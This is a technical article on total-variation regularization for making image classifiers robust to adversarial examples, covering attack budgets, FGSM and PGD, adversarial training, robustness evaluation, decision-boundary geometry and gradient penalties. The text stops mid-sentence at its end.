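# Total-variation regularization for training accurate and adversarially robust neural networks

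## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and total variation

Total-variation regularization trains neural networks with a penalty on how much a function changes over its whole domain. The total variation of a function is the integral of the size of its gradient, so rises and falls both add to it. Researchers working on image classifiers use the penalty to shorten and smooth the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another. They hope that small malicious changes to an image will then cross the boundary less often. However, several different quantities are called total variation, and some have no direct connection with the boundary.

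### Adversarial examples and attack budgets

Malicious changes to an input can be very small. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled the altered pictures "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they added random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large brought accuracy down to 0%. Some of the examples also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data.

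An image x is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attack budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. If a classifier assigns x to its correct class, an adversarial example is an image z within distance ε of x that the classifier assigns to a different class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call the set of permitted z the threat model.

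The threat model depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is its largest absolute entry, so an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel value separately. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares, so an ℓ2 budget limits the change as a whole. Robustness is usually tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ budget lets every colour value move by 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and moving all of them that far gives a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, well over the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget, however, allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Neither threat model contains the other, so a robustness figure means little unless its norm and ε are also given.

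Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when a stated attack perturbs them within a stated budget. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might cause more errors.

### The dual norm and gradient attacks

The choice of norm also determines how much an attacker can change a model's output with a given budget. Consider a linear score that multiplies each of 100 inputs by a weight of 0.1 and sums the results. The weights have an ℓ2 norm of √(100 × 0.01) = 1 and an ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, of 10. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.03, the attacker does best by moving each input by 0.003, which shifts the score by 0.03 × 1 = 0.03. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the attacker can move every input by 0.03, which shifts the score by 0.03 × 10 = 0.3,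 ten times as much.

In both cases the largest shift equals the budget times the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest value that w·d can take when d has length at most 1 in the attacker's norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, an ℓ∞ attack can shift the score by εmn. For images, this shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves further.

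They turned the same reasoning into an attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and the attacker wants to raise it. FGSM approximates the loss around x by a straight line and takes the best single ℓ∞ step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)),

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. One backward pass through the network supplies it. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this was enough to make one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the test digits.

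For a general norm, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, write the loss after an attacker's best step of small size ε as the original loss, plus ε times the dual norm of the gradient, plus an error of order ε². The dual norm of the gradient therefore measures, to first order, how vulnerable an image is. It is less clear how large a step this approximation covers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements against the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. The original image and its FGSM counterpart lay on different linear pieces of the network, and the network was markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in random ones.

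If the loss is nonlinear within the budget, several small steps will raise it more than one large step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the budget. It then repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and, if the result is outside the budget, moves it back inside. For an ℓ∞ budget, moving back means clipping each value to within ε of the original.

### Adversarial training

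The most direct defence is to train on the attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and δ for the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the attack. It has no exact solution for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD, then updated the weights on the resulting images as if they were ordinary training data. If the inner maximum really were small for every image, no attack within the budget could succeed.

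On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven PGD steps per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. All three attacks used the same network and budget, so the ten-point spread comes entirely from the strength of the attack.

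Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every weight update needs several extra gradient computations. Training against FGSM instead would take less, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how, within a few epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy under PGD drops to almost 0%, while accuracy under FGSM rises and may exceed clean accuracy. The loss surface has become strongly curved, so FGSM's straight-line step misses the places where the loss is high.

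Mądry and colleagues also observed that a simple boundary may separate the data points and still cut through the boxes of permitted changes around them. Separating the boxes can require a much more complicated boundary. In their experiments, small networks trained against PGD failed to learn one and predicted the same class for every input. This seems to conflict with the idea that a robust boundary should be short and smooth. Both can hold if the extra bends are needed to keep the boundary clear of the data and the total-variation penalty removes only other bends, but nothing guarantees this in advance.

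### How researchers test a defence

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The defence can then look robust because gradient-based attacks fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Adversarial training with PGD did not show the problem. The paper also lists warning signs of masking, such as one-step attacks beating iterative ones, or attacks sometimes failing even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

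Masking can be unintentional. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes no decisions. But it also pushes the predicted probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero, which leaves PGD without a gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found roughly this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD's estimate of its robustness much more accurate. This matters for any method that trains a network to have small gradients, because small gradients alone do not show that the decision boundary has moved.

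Partly for this reason, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of them uses a loss that does not change when the classifier's scores are rescaled. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the class. Square Attack uses no gradients and only queries the classifier's output. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

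Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a defence that passes it may still fall to an adaptive attack, which is designed for that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) lowered the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they attacked, although the inventors of nearly all of them had already tried some kind of adaptive attack. No single strategy worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, therefore uses AutoAttack as its standard test but also accepts adaptive evaluations.

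*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from that leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at ℓ∞ 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. Progress since 2017 has been large, but the most robust model still misclassifies about one test image in four under attack, including those it already got wrong without an attack.

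### Regularization and the 1992 denoising model

Adversarial training changes the data. Regularization leaves the data alone and changes the objective, to

training loss + λ × penalty,

where the penalty measures some unwanted property of the function and λ sets how much it counts. With λ at zero the penalty has no effect, and with a very large λ the function becomes simple and stops fitting the data. Finlay and colleagues prove a general bound for the range in between: the best regularized function has a training loss at most λ × P above the unregularized minimum, where P is the penalty that the unregularized solution would incur. A small λ can therefore do only limited damage on the training set, though the bound does not cover accuracy on new images.

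Total variation first became widely known as a penalty of this kind in image processing. In 1992 Leonid Rudin, Stanley Osher and Emad Fatemi proposed a way to remove noise from a picture without blurring it. Given a noisy image u₀, their model looks for the image u that minimises

λ ∫ |∇u| dx + ½ ∫ |u − u₀|² dx,

in the form that *Denoising of image gradients and total generalized variation denoising* (2017) uses. The first term is the total variation of the picture, and the second keeps the result close to the original.

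A row of 100 pixels shows why this works. The left half is 0 and the right half is 1, with an added ripple that alternates between 0.025 above and 0.025 below these levels. The edge contributes 1 to the total variation because the brightness rises by 1. The ripple contributes about 5, from nearly a hundred changes of 0.05. With λ = 0.1, smoothing away the ripple lowers the first term by about 0.5 and raises the second by only 0.03. Flattening the edge to a uniform grey would lower the first term by 0.1 and raise the second by 12.5. The minimiser therefore contains nearly all of the edge but not the ripple.

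Total variation penalizes the size of the gradient without squaring it, so a climb from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether it happens in one pixel or over ten. If the penalty squared the differences, the one-pixel jump would still add 1, but the ten-pixel ramp would add only 0.1, and the model would blur every edge. The drawback of total variation is staircasing, the tendency to turn smooth slopes into flat patches with jumps between them. *Some remarks on the staircasing phenomenon in total-variation based image denoising* (2014) proves that flat patches always form around the brightest and darkest points of the input, even without noise. Górny, Łasica and Matsoukas (2025), in *Adaptive double-phase Rudin-Osher-Fatemi denoising model*, reduce the effect by adding a squared term.

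Total variation is an appealing penalty for classification because a classifier's output has to change from one class to another somewhere, and total variation does not penalize an abrupt change more than a gradual one. It does penalize unnecessary changes, such as small islands of one class inside another. For an output that takes only the values 0 and 1, the total variation is exactly the perimeter of the region where the output is 1. The penalty also allows a very steep change close to a training image. A limit on the Lipschitz constant, the size of the largest gradient, would prevent this.

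### Four things whose variation can be penalised

An image is a function that assigns a brightness to each position. A classifier is also a function, but its inputs are whole images, so moving a short distance in its domain means changing the image slightly. For CIFAR-10, that domain has 3,072 dimensions, while the domain of an image has two. Total-variation methods deal with the variation of either the image or the classifier.

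| Function that varies | What a small move in its domain is | Usual form of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's output, as a function of its input | From one possible image to a similar one | Integral of the size of the output's gradient over all inputs |
| The loss, as a function of the input | From one possible image to a similar one | Average norm of the loss gradient at the training images |
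| A feature map, one of the grids of numbers that a network computes between its layers | From one position in the grid to the next | Sum of absolute differences between neighbouring entries |
| The input image | From one pixel to the next | Sum of absolute differences between neighbouring pixels |

The first two penalties concern change between possible inputs, which is what an attacker exploits. The last two concern change between neighbouring pixels of the same image or feature map. Their link with robustness is indirect, because the smoothness of an image does not determine how far it lies from a decision boundary. Removing noise from the input before classifying it belongs with these last two. Even for the first two penalties, what one can compute falls short of the integral, since the average in the second row samples the gradient only at the training images and not between them.

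All four differ from the total variation distance of probability theory, which compares two distributions by the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For example, the distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time is 0.2. Machine learning papers also use this distance and abbreviate it as TV, but it does not measure how smooth a classifier or an image is.

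## The total variation of a classifier and the length of its decision boundary

Take a classifier with two classes, and let f(x) be the probability that it gives to class 1. It answers 1 where f(x) exceeds ½ and 0 elsewhere. If f is smooth, its total variation over the space of possible inputs is

TV(f) = ∫ |∇f(x)| dx.

In one dimension, a function that climbs from 0 to 1, drops to 0.4 and climbs back to 1 has total variation 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2.

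A classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 jumps at its boundary, where it has no gradient. A more general definition of TV(f) is therefore the largest value of ∫ f div φ dx over smooth vector fields φ whose vectors have length at most 1 and which vanish near the edge of the domain. Integration by parts turns this integral into −∫ ∇f·φ dx. If f is smooth, the integral is largest when φ points opposite the gradient with length 1, which gives back ∫ |∇f| dx. The general definition also works for jumps because it doesn't require a derivative of f.

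García Trillos and Slepčev (2014), in *Continuum Limit of Total Variation on Point Clouds*, use a weighted version in which the arrow at x may have length up to ψ(x). For smooth f this gives ∫ |∇f| ψ dx. Their weight is the square of the data density, because they compare pairs of data points. An attacker starts from a single input, so the natural weight for robustness is the density ρ itself. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, use this weight and measure the gradient in the dual norm:

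TV(f; ρ) = ∫ ‖∇f(x)‖* ρ(x) dx.

Total variation weighted by the data density is the average size of the classifier's gradient over the data, so training can estimate it from a sample of images. Unweighted total variation counts every part of pixel space equally, including the vast regions of random noise that no camera would record.

### The coarea formula

The coarea formula connects total variation with boundaries. Cut the graph of f at height t and measure the perimeter of the region where f lies above the cut. Adding up these perimeters over all heights gives the total variation:

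TV(f) = ∫ Per({x : f(x) > t}) dt.

The formula is easy to check for a cone of height 1 and base radius 1. Its slope is 1 everywhere on the base, so its total variation is the area of the base, π. The cut at height t is a circle of radius 1 − t and perimeter 2π(1 − t), and integrating these perimeters from t = 0 to t = 1 also gives π. The formula holds for every function of finite total variation, and almost every cut of such a function has a finite perimeter (*Weighted TV minimization and applications to vortex density models*, 2015).

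If a classifier outputs only 0 and 1, every threshold between them gives the same region, where the classifier outputs 1. Its total variation is therefore the perimeter of that region, which is a length in two dimensions, a surface area in three, and the corresponding quantity in higher dimensions. In the weighted version, each piece of the boundary is weighted by the data density there.

A drop in total variation does not by itself prove that the decision boundary has become shorter. The total variation of a network's output f, which lies between 0 and 1, is the average perimeter over all thresholds in that range, while the decision boundary corresponds only to the threshold ½. Replacing f by ½ + (f − ½)/10 squeezes every output into the range 0.45 to 0.55. The predicted classes and the boundary stay the same, but the total variation falls to a tenth. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU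 Classifiers* (2023) similarly objects that gradient penalties in general do not target the decision boundary directly. In practice, the training loss discourages this squeeze, because with a top probability of 0.55 the usual cross-entropy loss is at least about 0.6 per image, while a confident correct answer has a loss near zero.

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, avoid this problem by choosing the threshold at random. An attacker can change the answer for an input x when the threshold lies between the lowest and highest values of f within reach of x. The share of inputs near the boundary, averaged over thresholds, therefore equals the average gap between these two values. If this average is small, most thresholds give a robust classifier. At least four fifths of all thresholds keep both the error and the share of inputs near the boundary within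 ten times their averages, but the threshold ½ may not be one of them.

### Why a shorter boundary should help

Varshney and Willsky (2010), in *Classification Using Geometric Level Sets*, penalised the surface area of the decision boundary three years before adversarial examples had their name, and described the penalty as new to machine learning. The case for using it against attacks rests on two premises:

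1. An attack can flip a correct answer only if the input lies within ε of the decision boundary.
2. If ε is small and the boundary is smooth, the share of such inputs is about ε times the density-weighted length of the boundary.

If both are true, a shorter boundary leaves fewer inputs exposed.

The premise about distance holds by definition if distance is measured in the attacker's norm. The straight path from an input to its adversarial example starts in one region and ends in another, so it crosses the boundary. But closeness to the boundary accounts for only part of the error under attack. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) splits that error into the ordinary error and the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker can flip. The penalty therefore makes sense only alongside a training loss, since a classifier that always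 gives the same answer has no boundary and can't be flipped, yet is wrong half the time when two classes are equally common.

The premise about length comes from thin strips along the boundary. Let ρ₀ and ρ₁ be the densities of the two classes, which add up to ρ. On the side where the classifier answers 1, the attacker can flip correct answers in a strip of width ε, and the inputs there with correct answers have density ρ₁. On the other side they have density ρ₀. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, measure the two strips in this way. If the densities are continuous and the strips thin, the exposed share is about

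ε × ∫ over the boundary of (ρ₀ + ρ₁),

which is ε times the weighted length.

When the classes meet abruptly, this estimate can be too low by a factor of two. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, give a one-dimensional example in which inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, with class 1 to the left of zero and class 0 to the right. A boundary at zero makes no errors, so an attacker can flip a correct answer for every input within ε of it. Since the density is ½ on each side, the exposed share of inputs is ε, but the estimate is ε/2. If the labels are swapped, the same boundary exposes no inputs, because every answer is already wrong.

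Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, compare a single flat boundary with a classifier that outputs the sign of the product of many coordinates. With 100 coordinates, this classifier switches class at 100 different hyperplanes. If each coordinate of the input follows a standard normal distribution, about 0.8% of inputs lie within 0.01 of a single hyperplane through the centre. About 55% lie within 0.01 of at least one of the 100 hyperplanes, which is less than the combined 80% because the strips around them overlap. Because the boundary is so long, a perturbation of size 0.01 is enough to change the class of most inputs, even though a typical input has length 10.

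For ℓ∞ attacks, the direction of the boundary matters as well as its length. An attacker who may change every colour value by up to ε can move an image only ε towards a boundary perpendicular to one coordinate axis. If the boundary's normal instead has equal components along all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker can move the image √3,072 × ε towards it, about 55 times as far. Each piece of boundary therefore needs a weight equal to the ℓ1 norm of its unit normal, which the dual norm in the formula of Lunk and colleagues supplies. In their two-dimensional experiments, ordinary training gave a strongly oscillating boundary, while a total-variation penalty gave a shorter one with stretches parallel to the axes.

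Even the best possible classifier may not have a boundary of moderate length. Zhang and colleagues work out how fast the unavoidable added error from an attack grows with the attack budget ε, for the hardest data distributions of a given smoothness. If the true probability of class 1 is smooth enough and seldom stays near ½, the added error is proportional to ε, as the boundary-length argument predicts. Otherwise it grows as a fractional power of ε. In one of their cases the power is 0.75, so a budget of 0.0001 adds an error on the order of 0.001, ten times as much as under proportional growth.

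The fractional power arises because the favoured class can change back and forth over many short intervals. On each interval, a classifier can keep the same label and make some errors, or switch labels and expose a band of inputs to attack. In the same case, keeping the label over an interval of width h adds about h² to the error, while switching adds about ε. Keeping the label is therefore better on every interval narrower than about √ε, which is 0.01 for this budget. This supports the idea behind the penalty, since a robust classifier should drop small regions even when they are correct on average. Dropping them does not reduce accuracy where both classes are equally likely. Bungert and colleagues note that ordinary training leaves the labels of such inputs arbitrary.

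### Steps, sawteeth, pockets and empty space

In one dimension, a step from 0 to 1 has variation 1, however steep it is and wherever it occurs. Suppose that class 0 is spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, class 1 is spread evenly from 0.6 to 1, and an attack can move an input by up to 0.05. It cannot push any input across a boundary at 0.5, but if the boundary is at 0.401, it can push across the inputs between 0.351 and 0.4, which are about 6% of the data. Both boundaries have plain variation 1 and, because they lie where there are no data, weighted variation 0, so neither penalty favours the safer boundary at 0.5.

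The gap matters because the weighted length depends only on the data density on the boundary itself, while an attack can start from a point up to ε away. Bungert and Stinson avoid this problem in their limit theorem by assuming that the data density is positive everywhere. That is doubtful for photographs, since most combinations of pixel values look like noise. Leaving boundary in empty space unpenalized does have an advantage, because a robust boundary may need extra bends to stay clear of the data, and those that run through a gap add nothing to the weighted penalty. The nonlocal version of total variation, which includes changes anywhere within the attack budget, does distinguish 0.401 from 0.5.

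Sawtooth boundaries cause the opposite error. A boundary that zigzags with slope 3 is √(1 + 3²) ≈ 3.16 times as long as a straight one, however small the teeth are, and the ratio is 4 with the ℓ1 weighting for ℓ∞ attacks. If the teeth are much larger than ε, the exposed share grows by about the same factor. If they are only ε/10 high, all inputs within ε of the boundary lie in a band of height ε/10 + 2ε = 2.1ε, compared with 2ε for a straight boundary. The penalty more than triples, but the exposure to an ℓ2 attack rises by at most about 5%.

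As the teeth shrink, the region approaches one with a straight edge, but its perimeter stays at 3.16 times the straight length. García Trillos and Slepčev state the general rule that the limit of a sequence of functions can have less variation than the functions leading to it, as here, but never more. A total-variation penalty thus removes fine zigzags even when they do little harm. This wastes some of the penalty's effect but does not make the classifier less robust.

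Small pockets are a more serious problem. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has a surface proportional to r^(d−1), so a wrongly labelled pocket adds almost nothing to the boundary length when r is small and d is large. An attacker can still reach it from anywhere within ε of its edge. For a pocket of radius ε/10, the volume from which an attacker can reach it is larger than ε times its surface by a factor of 6 in two dimensions, 44 in three and about 260 million in ten. In ten dimensions, enough of these pockets could be scattered to expose every input to attack, while the share of exposed inputs estimated from boundary length would still be below one in a million.

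Lange and colleagues attribute the weakness of classifiers with planted backdoors to islands of this kind. The islands contain so little probability that random test inputs rarely land in them, but a small deliberate change is enough to reach one. Because the perimeter describes only what happens as the attack radius goes to zero, they also require the share of inputs within r of the boundary to be at most K × r, with the same constant K for every radius r. A classifier with an island far smaller than the attack budget can satisfy a limit on its perimeter but violate this condition.

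*A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology* (2018) penalises the separate pieces of the boundary instead of its roughness. It argues that penalising overall roughness can flatten useful bends before it removes unwanted pieces. The paper tests the idea on kernel classifiers, which are much smaller than modern image networks.

The boundary-length estimate can also fail without any pockets if ε is too large. Suppose that inputs follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions and that a classifier is wrong on 1% of them. The error region with the shortest weighted boundary is everything beyond a flat plane 2.33 from the centre. With ε = 2.33, an attacker can push another 49% of inputs into this region, although ε times the weighted length is only 6%. This ε is about 4% of the length of a typical input, which is 55. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses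 the same effect on a high-dimensional sphere, where even a small error region lies close to most points. It presents the result as a warning about geometry and questions whether this effect alone explains adversarial examples in practice. Real images are far from normally distributed, and the argument does not show that a classifier must misclassify 1% of them.

### Lipschitz, Tikhonov and weight decay

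Three other penalties also discourage functions that change too much. The first penalizes the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest gradient magnitude. The second, Tikhonov regularization, penalizes the integral of the squared gradient, ∫ |∇f|² dx. *Partial Differential Equation Regularization for Supervised Machine Learning* (Oberman, 2019) presents it alongside total variation, as the classical choice for smooth signals. The third, weight decay, penalizes the sum of the network's squared weights, so it affects the function only indirectly.

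Functions that rise linearly from 0 to 1 show most clearly how the first two differ from total variation. The last row uses a narrow spike of height 1 and radius r in more than two dimensions.

| Function | Total variation | Tikhonov | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One climb over a width of 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| One climb over a width of 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Ten alternating climbs and falls, each over 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
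| Spike whose radius r shrinks towards zero | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 | Grows as 1/r |

Total variation grows with the number of crossings between classes, regardless of their steepness, while the Lipschitz constant depends only on the steepest crossing. Tikhonov regularization penalizes both number and steepness but, like total variation, barely penalizes small pockets. The gradient on the spike is 1/r over a volume proportional to r^d, so the integral of the squared gradient is proportional to r^(d−2), which also vanishes as r → 0 when d > 2.

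Of these three, only the Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee for each input, because total variation and Tikhonov regularization control only averages. If f(x) = 0.9 and the constant is 2, the output has to fall by 0.4, to the threshold of 0.5, before the answer changes, so the attacker must move the input by at least 0.4/2 = 0.2. This holds for any attack method and for inputs outside the training set.

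The guarantee depends on knowing the Lipschitz constant over the whole domain. Finlay and colleagues warn that the largest gradient at the training images can grossly underestimate it. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives an upper bound, but the gap between this bound and the true constant can grow exponentially with the number of layers. A strict limit may also reduce accuracy. Lange and colleagues reject a fixed Lipschitz limit for their own method because a function that closely fits 0/1 labels has to change sharply where the classes meet. If a wide gap separates the classes, the function can change gradually and still fit the labels. Finlay and colleagues use both a total-variation term for the average gradient and a Lipschitz term for the largest in their objective.

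Weight decay is harder to compare with total variation because different weights can produce the same function. For networks with one hidden layer, Lunk and colleagues therefore measure a function by the smallest weight decay penalty among all sets of weights that produce it. For a linear function with weights w, this gives the ℓ2 norm of w, whereas total variation with ℓ∞ attacks gives the ℓ1 norm. Weight decay thus penalizes a single weight of 1 and a hundred weights of 0.1 equally, although an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the score ten times as far in the second case.

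Weight decay does give a weak guarantee for each input in such networks. The gradient is a sum of contributions from the hidden neurons, and each contribution is at most half the sum of that neuron's squared weights. The total, ½ Σ (aᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖²), where wᵢ are the weights into neuron i and aᵢ is the weight out of it, is therefore an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant for ℓ2 attacks. A spike of height 1 and radius r has a penalty of at least 1/r, so weight decay penalises sharp pockets that total variation does not prevent. But the bound is loose because it assumes that all the neurons' contributions point in the same direction at once, and for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 images it can be up to 55 times weaker still. Weight decay also usually leaves out the biases, the constants added inside each neuron, so it does not directly penalise moving the boundary closer to the data.

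## Total variation as a penalty on input gradients

Integrating a gradient over the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images is computationally infeasible, so training needs a version of total variation that can be estimated from a sample. Finlay and colleagues penalize the average size of the loss gradient at the training images. They derive this penalty from how much a small attack increases the loss, and the derivation shows that adversarial training with a single gradient step already includes it.

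### From a small attack to a penalty

Let ℓ(x) be the loss on an image x with its correct label. An attacker moves x by ε in a direction d, where d has length at most 1 in the attacker's norm. The new loss is

ℓ(x + εd) = ℓ(x) + ε d·∇ℓ(x) + O(ε²).

The attacker controls only d and wants d·∇ℓ(x) to be as large as possible. As with the weights of a linear score, the maximum is the dual norm: ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ for an ℓ∞ budget, where the best d is the sign of each gradient entry, and ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget, where the best d points along the gradient. The worst loss within the budget is therefore

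ℓ(x) + ε ‖∇ℓ(x)‖* + O(ε²).

Dropping the remainder and averaging over n training images gives the training objective

(1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ) + ε × (1/n) Σ ‖∇ℓ(xᵢ)‖*.

Finlay and colleagues call the second average the total-variation term. In the derivation, ε is the attack budget, but in their experiments they treat it as a tunable penalty weight.

This term samples the gradient only at the training images, so a network can lower the term by becoming flat only at those images. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) found a striking gap between gradient norms on training and test images, and suggested that small gradients do not carry over well to new data.

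A penalty sampled only at the training points can miss much of the total variation. In a one-dimensional example, one training point lies at 0 and another, of the other class, at 1, and the output follows a logistic curve centred on 0.5. Raising the curve's steepness from 10 to 40 reduces the slope at both points from about 0.07 to less than one ten-millionth, while the true total variation between them hardly changes, from 0.99 to 1.00. The sampled penalty therefore favours the steeper curve, although it was not meant to encourage abrupt changes between classes.

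The size of the image also affects the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues argue from linearity that the damage from an ℓ∞ attack grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for almost all common architectures at the start of training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows only as the square root of the number of inputs, because standard initialisation gives a neuron smaller weights when it has more inputs. Doubling an image's width and height therefore roughly doubles the network's initial vulnerability to the same ℓ∞ budget.

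### One-step adversarial training and linear scores

One-step adversarial training replaces each image by x + εd, with d chosen as above, and minimises the loss there. By the expansion, this loss equals ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖* up to an error of order ε². Training on FGSM images is therefore equivalent, to first order, to adding an ℓ1 penalty on the loss gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the clean and attacked images equally, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that this halves the penalty's weight to ε/2.

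Training follows the derivative of the objective with respect to the weights, so the derivatives have to agree as well as the values. FGSM training holds d fixed while it computes the weight update, so, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, it cannot account for how the attacker will react to the new weights. This makes no difference to first order, because the dual norm is a maximum over d, and near a maximum a small change in d has no first-order effect on the value. The derivative of the dual norm is therefore the one obtained with d held fixed, as in FGSM training.

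The agreement can be exact for a linear score. Let the score be w·x + b, the label y be +1 or −1, and the loss be −y(w·x + b). The gradient with respect to x is then constant for each label, so the remainder is zero and the strongest ℓ∞ attack of any size ε raises the loss by exactly ε‖w‖₁.

The usual logistic loss is curved, so the first-order approximation still gives the exact attack direction but not the exact increase in loss. An image with margin m = y(w·x + b) has loss log(1 + e^(−m)), and the worst attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. Suppose m = 2 and ‖w‖₁ = 10. With ε = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.19, while the first-order penalty is 0.12. With ε = 0.3, the attack changes the predicted class and the loss rises by 1.19, but the penalty is only 0.36. The penalty therefore underestimates the damage most when the attack succeeds. In a deep network, the score is also nonlinear in the input,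 so the penalty can be too low or too high.

In the logistic case, the term ε‖w‖₁ is inside the loss, so it matters less once an image has a wide margin. Goodfellow and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the weights, which does not weaken as the margin grows. On MNIST, they got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 weight penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on the training set.

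### Why the choice of loss or output matters

A penalty on the loss gradient fades in the same way. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is −log p, so

‖∇ℓ‖ = ‖∇p‖ / p.

The loss gradient is nearly the same size as the probability gradient at p = 0.99, but ten times as large at p = 0.1. A penalty on the loss gradient therefore puts extra weight on images that the network classifies badly.

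This penalty differs more from a penalty on the raw scores, which the network later converts into probabilities. With two classes and a score difference m in favour of the correct one, ‖∇ℓ‖ = (1 − p)‖∇m‖. If m = 3 and ‖∇m‖ = 5, the loss gradient is 0.24. Multiplying all scores by 3 makes the network more confident without moving its decision boundary. The gradient of the score difference triples, but 1 − p falls from 0.047 to 0.0001, so the loss gradient drops to about 0.002. Training can therefore lower the penalty more than a hundredfold without making the network more robust, whereas the same scaling would triple a penalty on the raw scores.

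*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes an alternative that works on images the network classifies confidently. It replaces the correct label in the loss with equal probabilities for all classes and penalises the input gradient of that loss. With two classes, this gradient has norm |p − ½| × ‖∇m‖, which is about half the score gradient when the network is confident and zero at the decision boundary.

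The main reason for penalising the gradient of the loss, rather than those of the outputs, is that it takes less computation. The loss has one gradient, whereas a classifier with 100 classes has 100 outputs, each with its own. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) penalises the ℓ1 norm of every output's gradient. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, notes that computing time for the squared version of such a penalty grows in proportion to the number of classes, and gives a method that saves up to a third of that time in networks built from piecewise linear units.

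### Two ways to compute the penalty

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the direct method, double backpropagation, in the early 1990s. They penalised the squared gradient and wanted better accuracy on new data, long before anyone worried about adversarial examples. For the total-variation term the method runs as follows:

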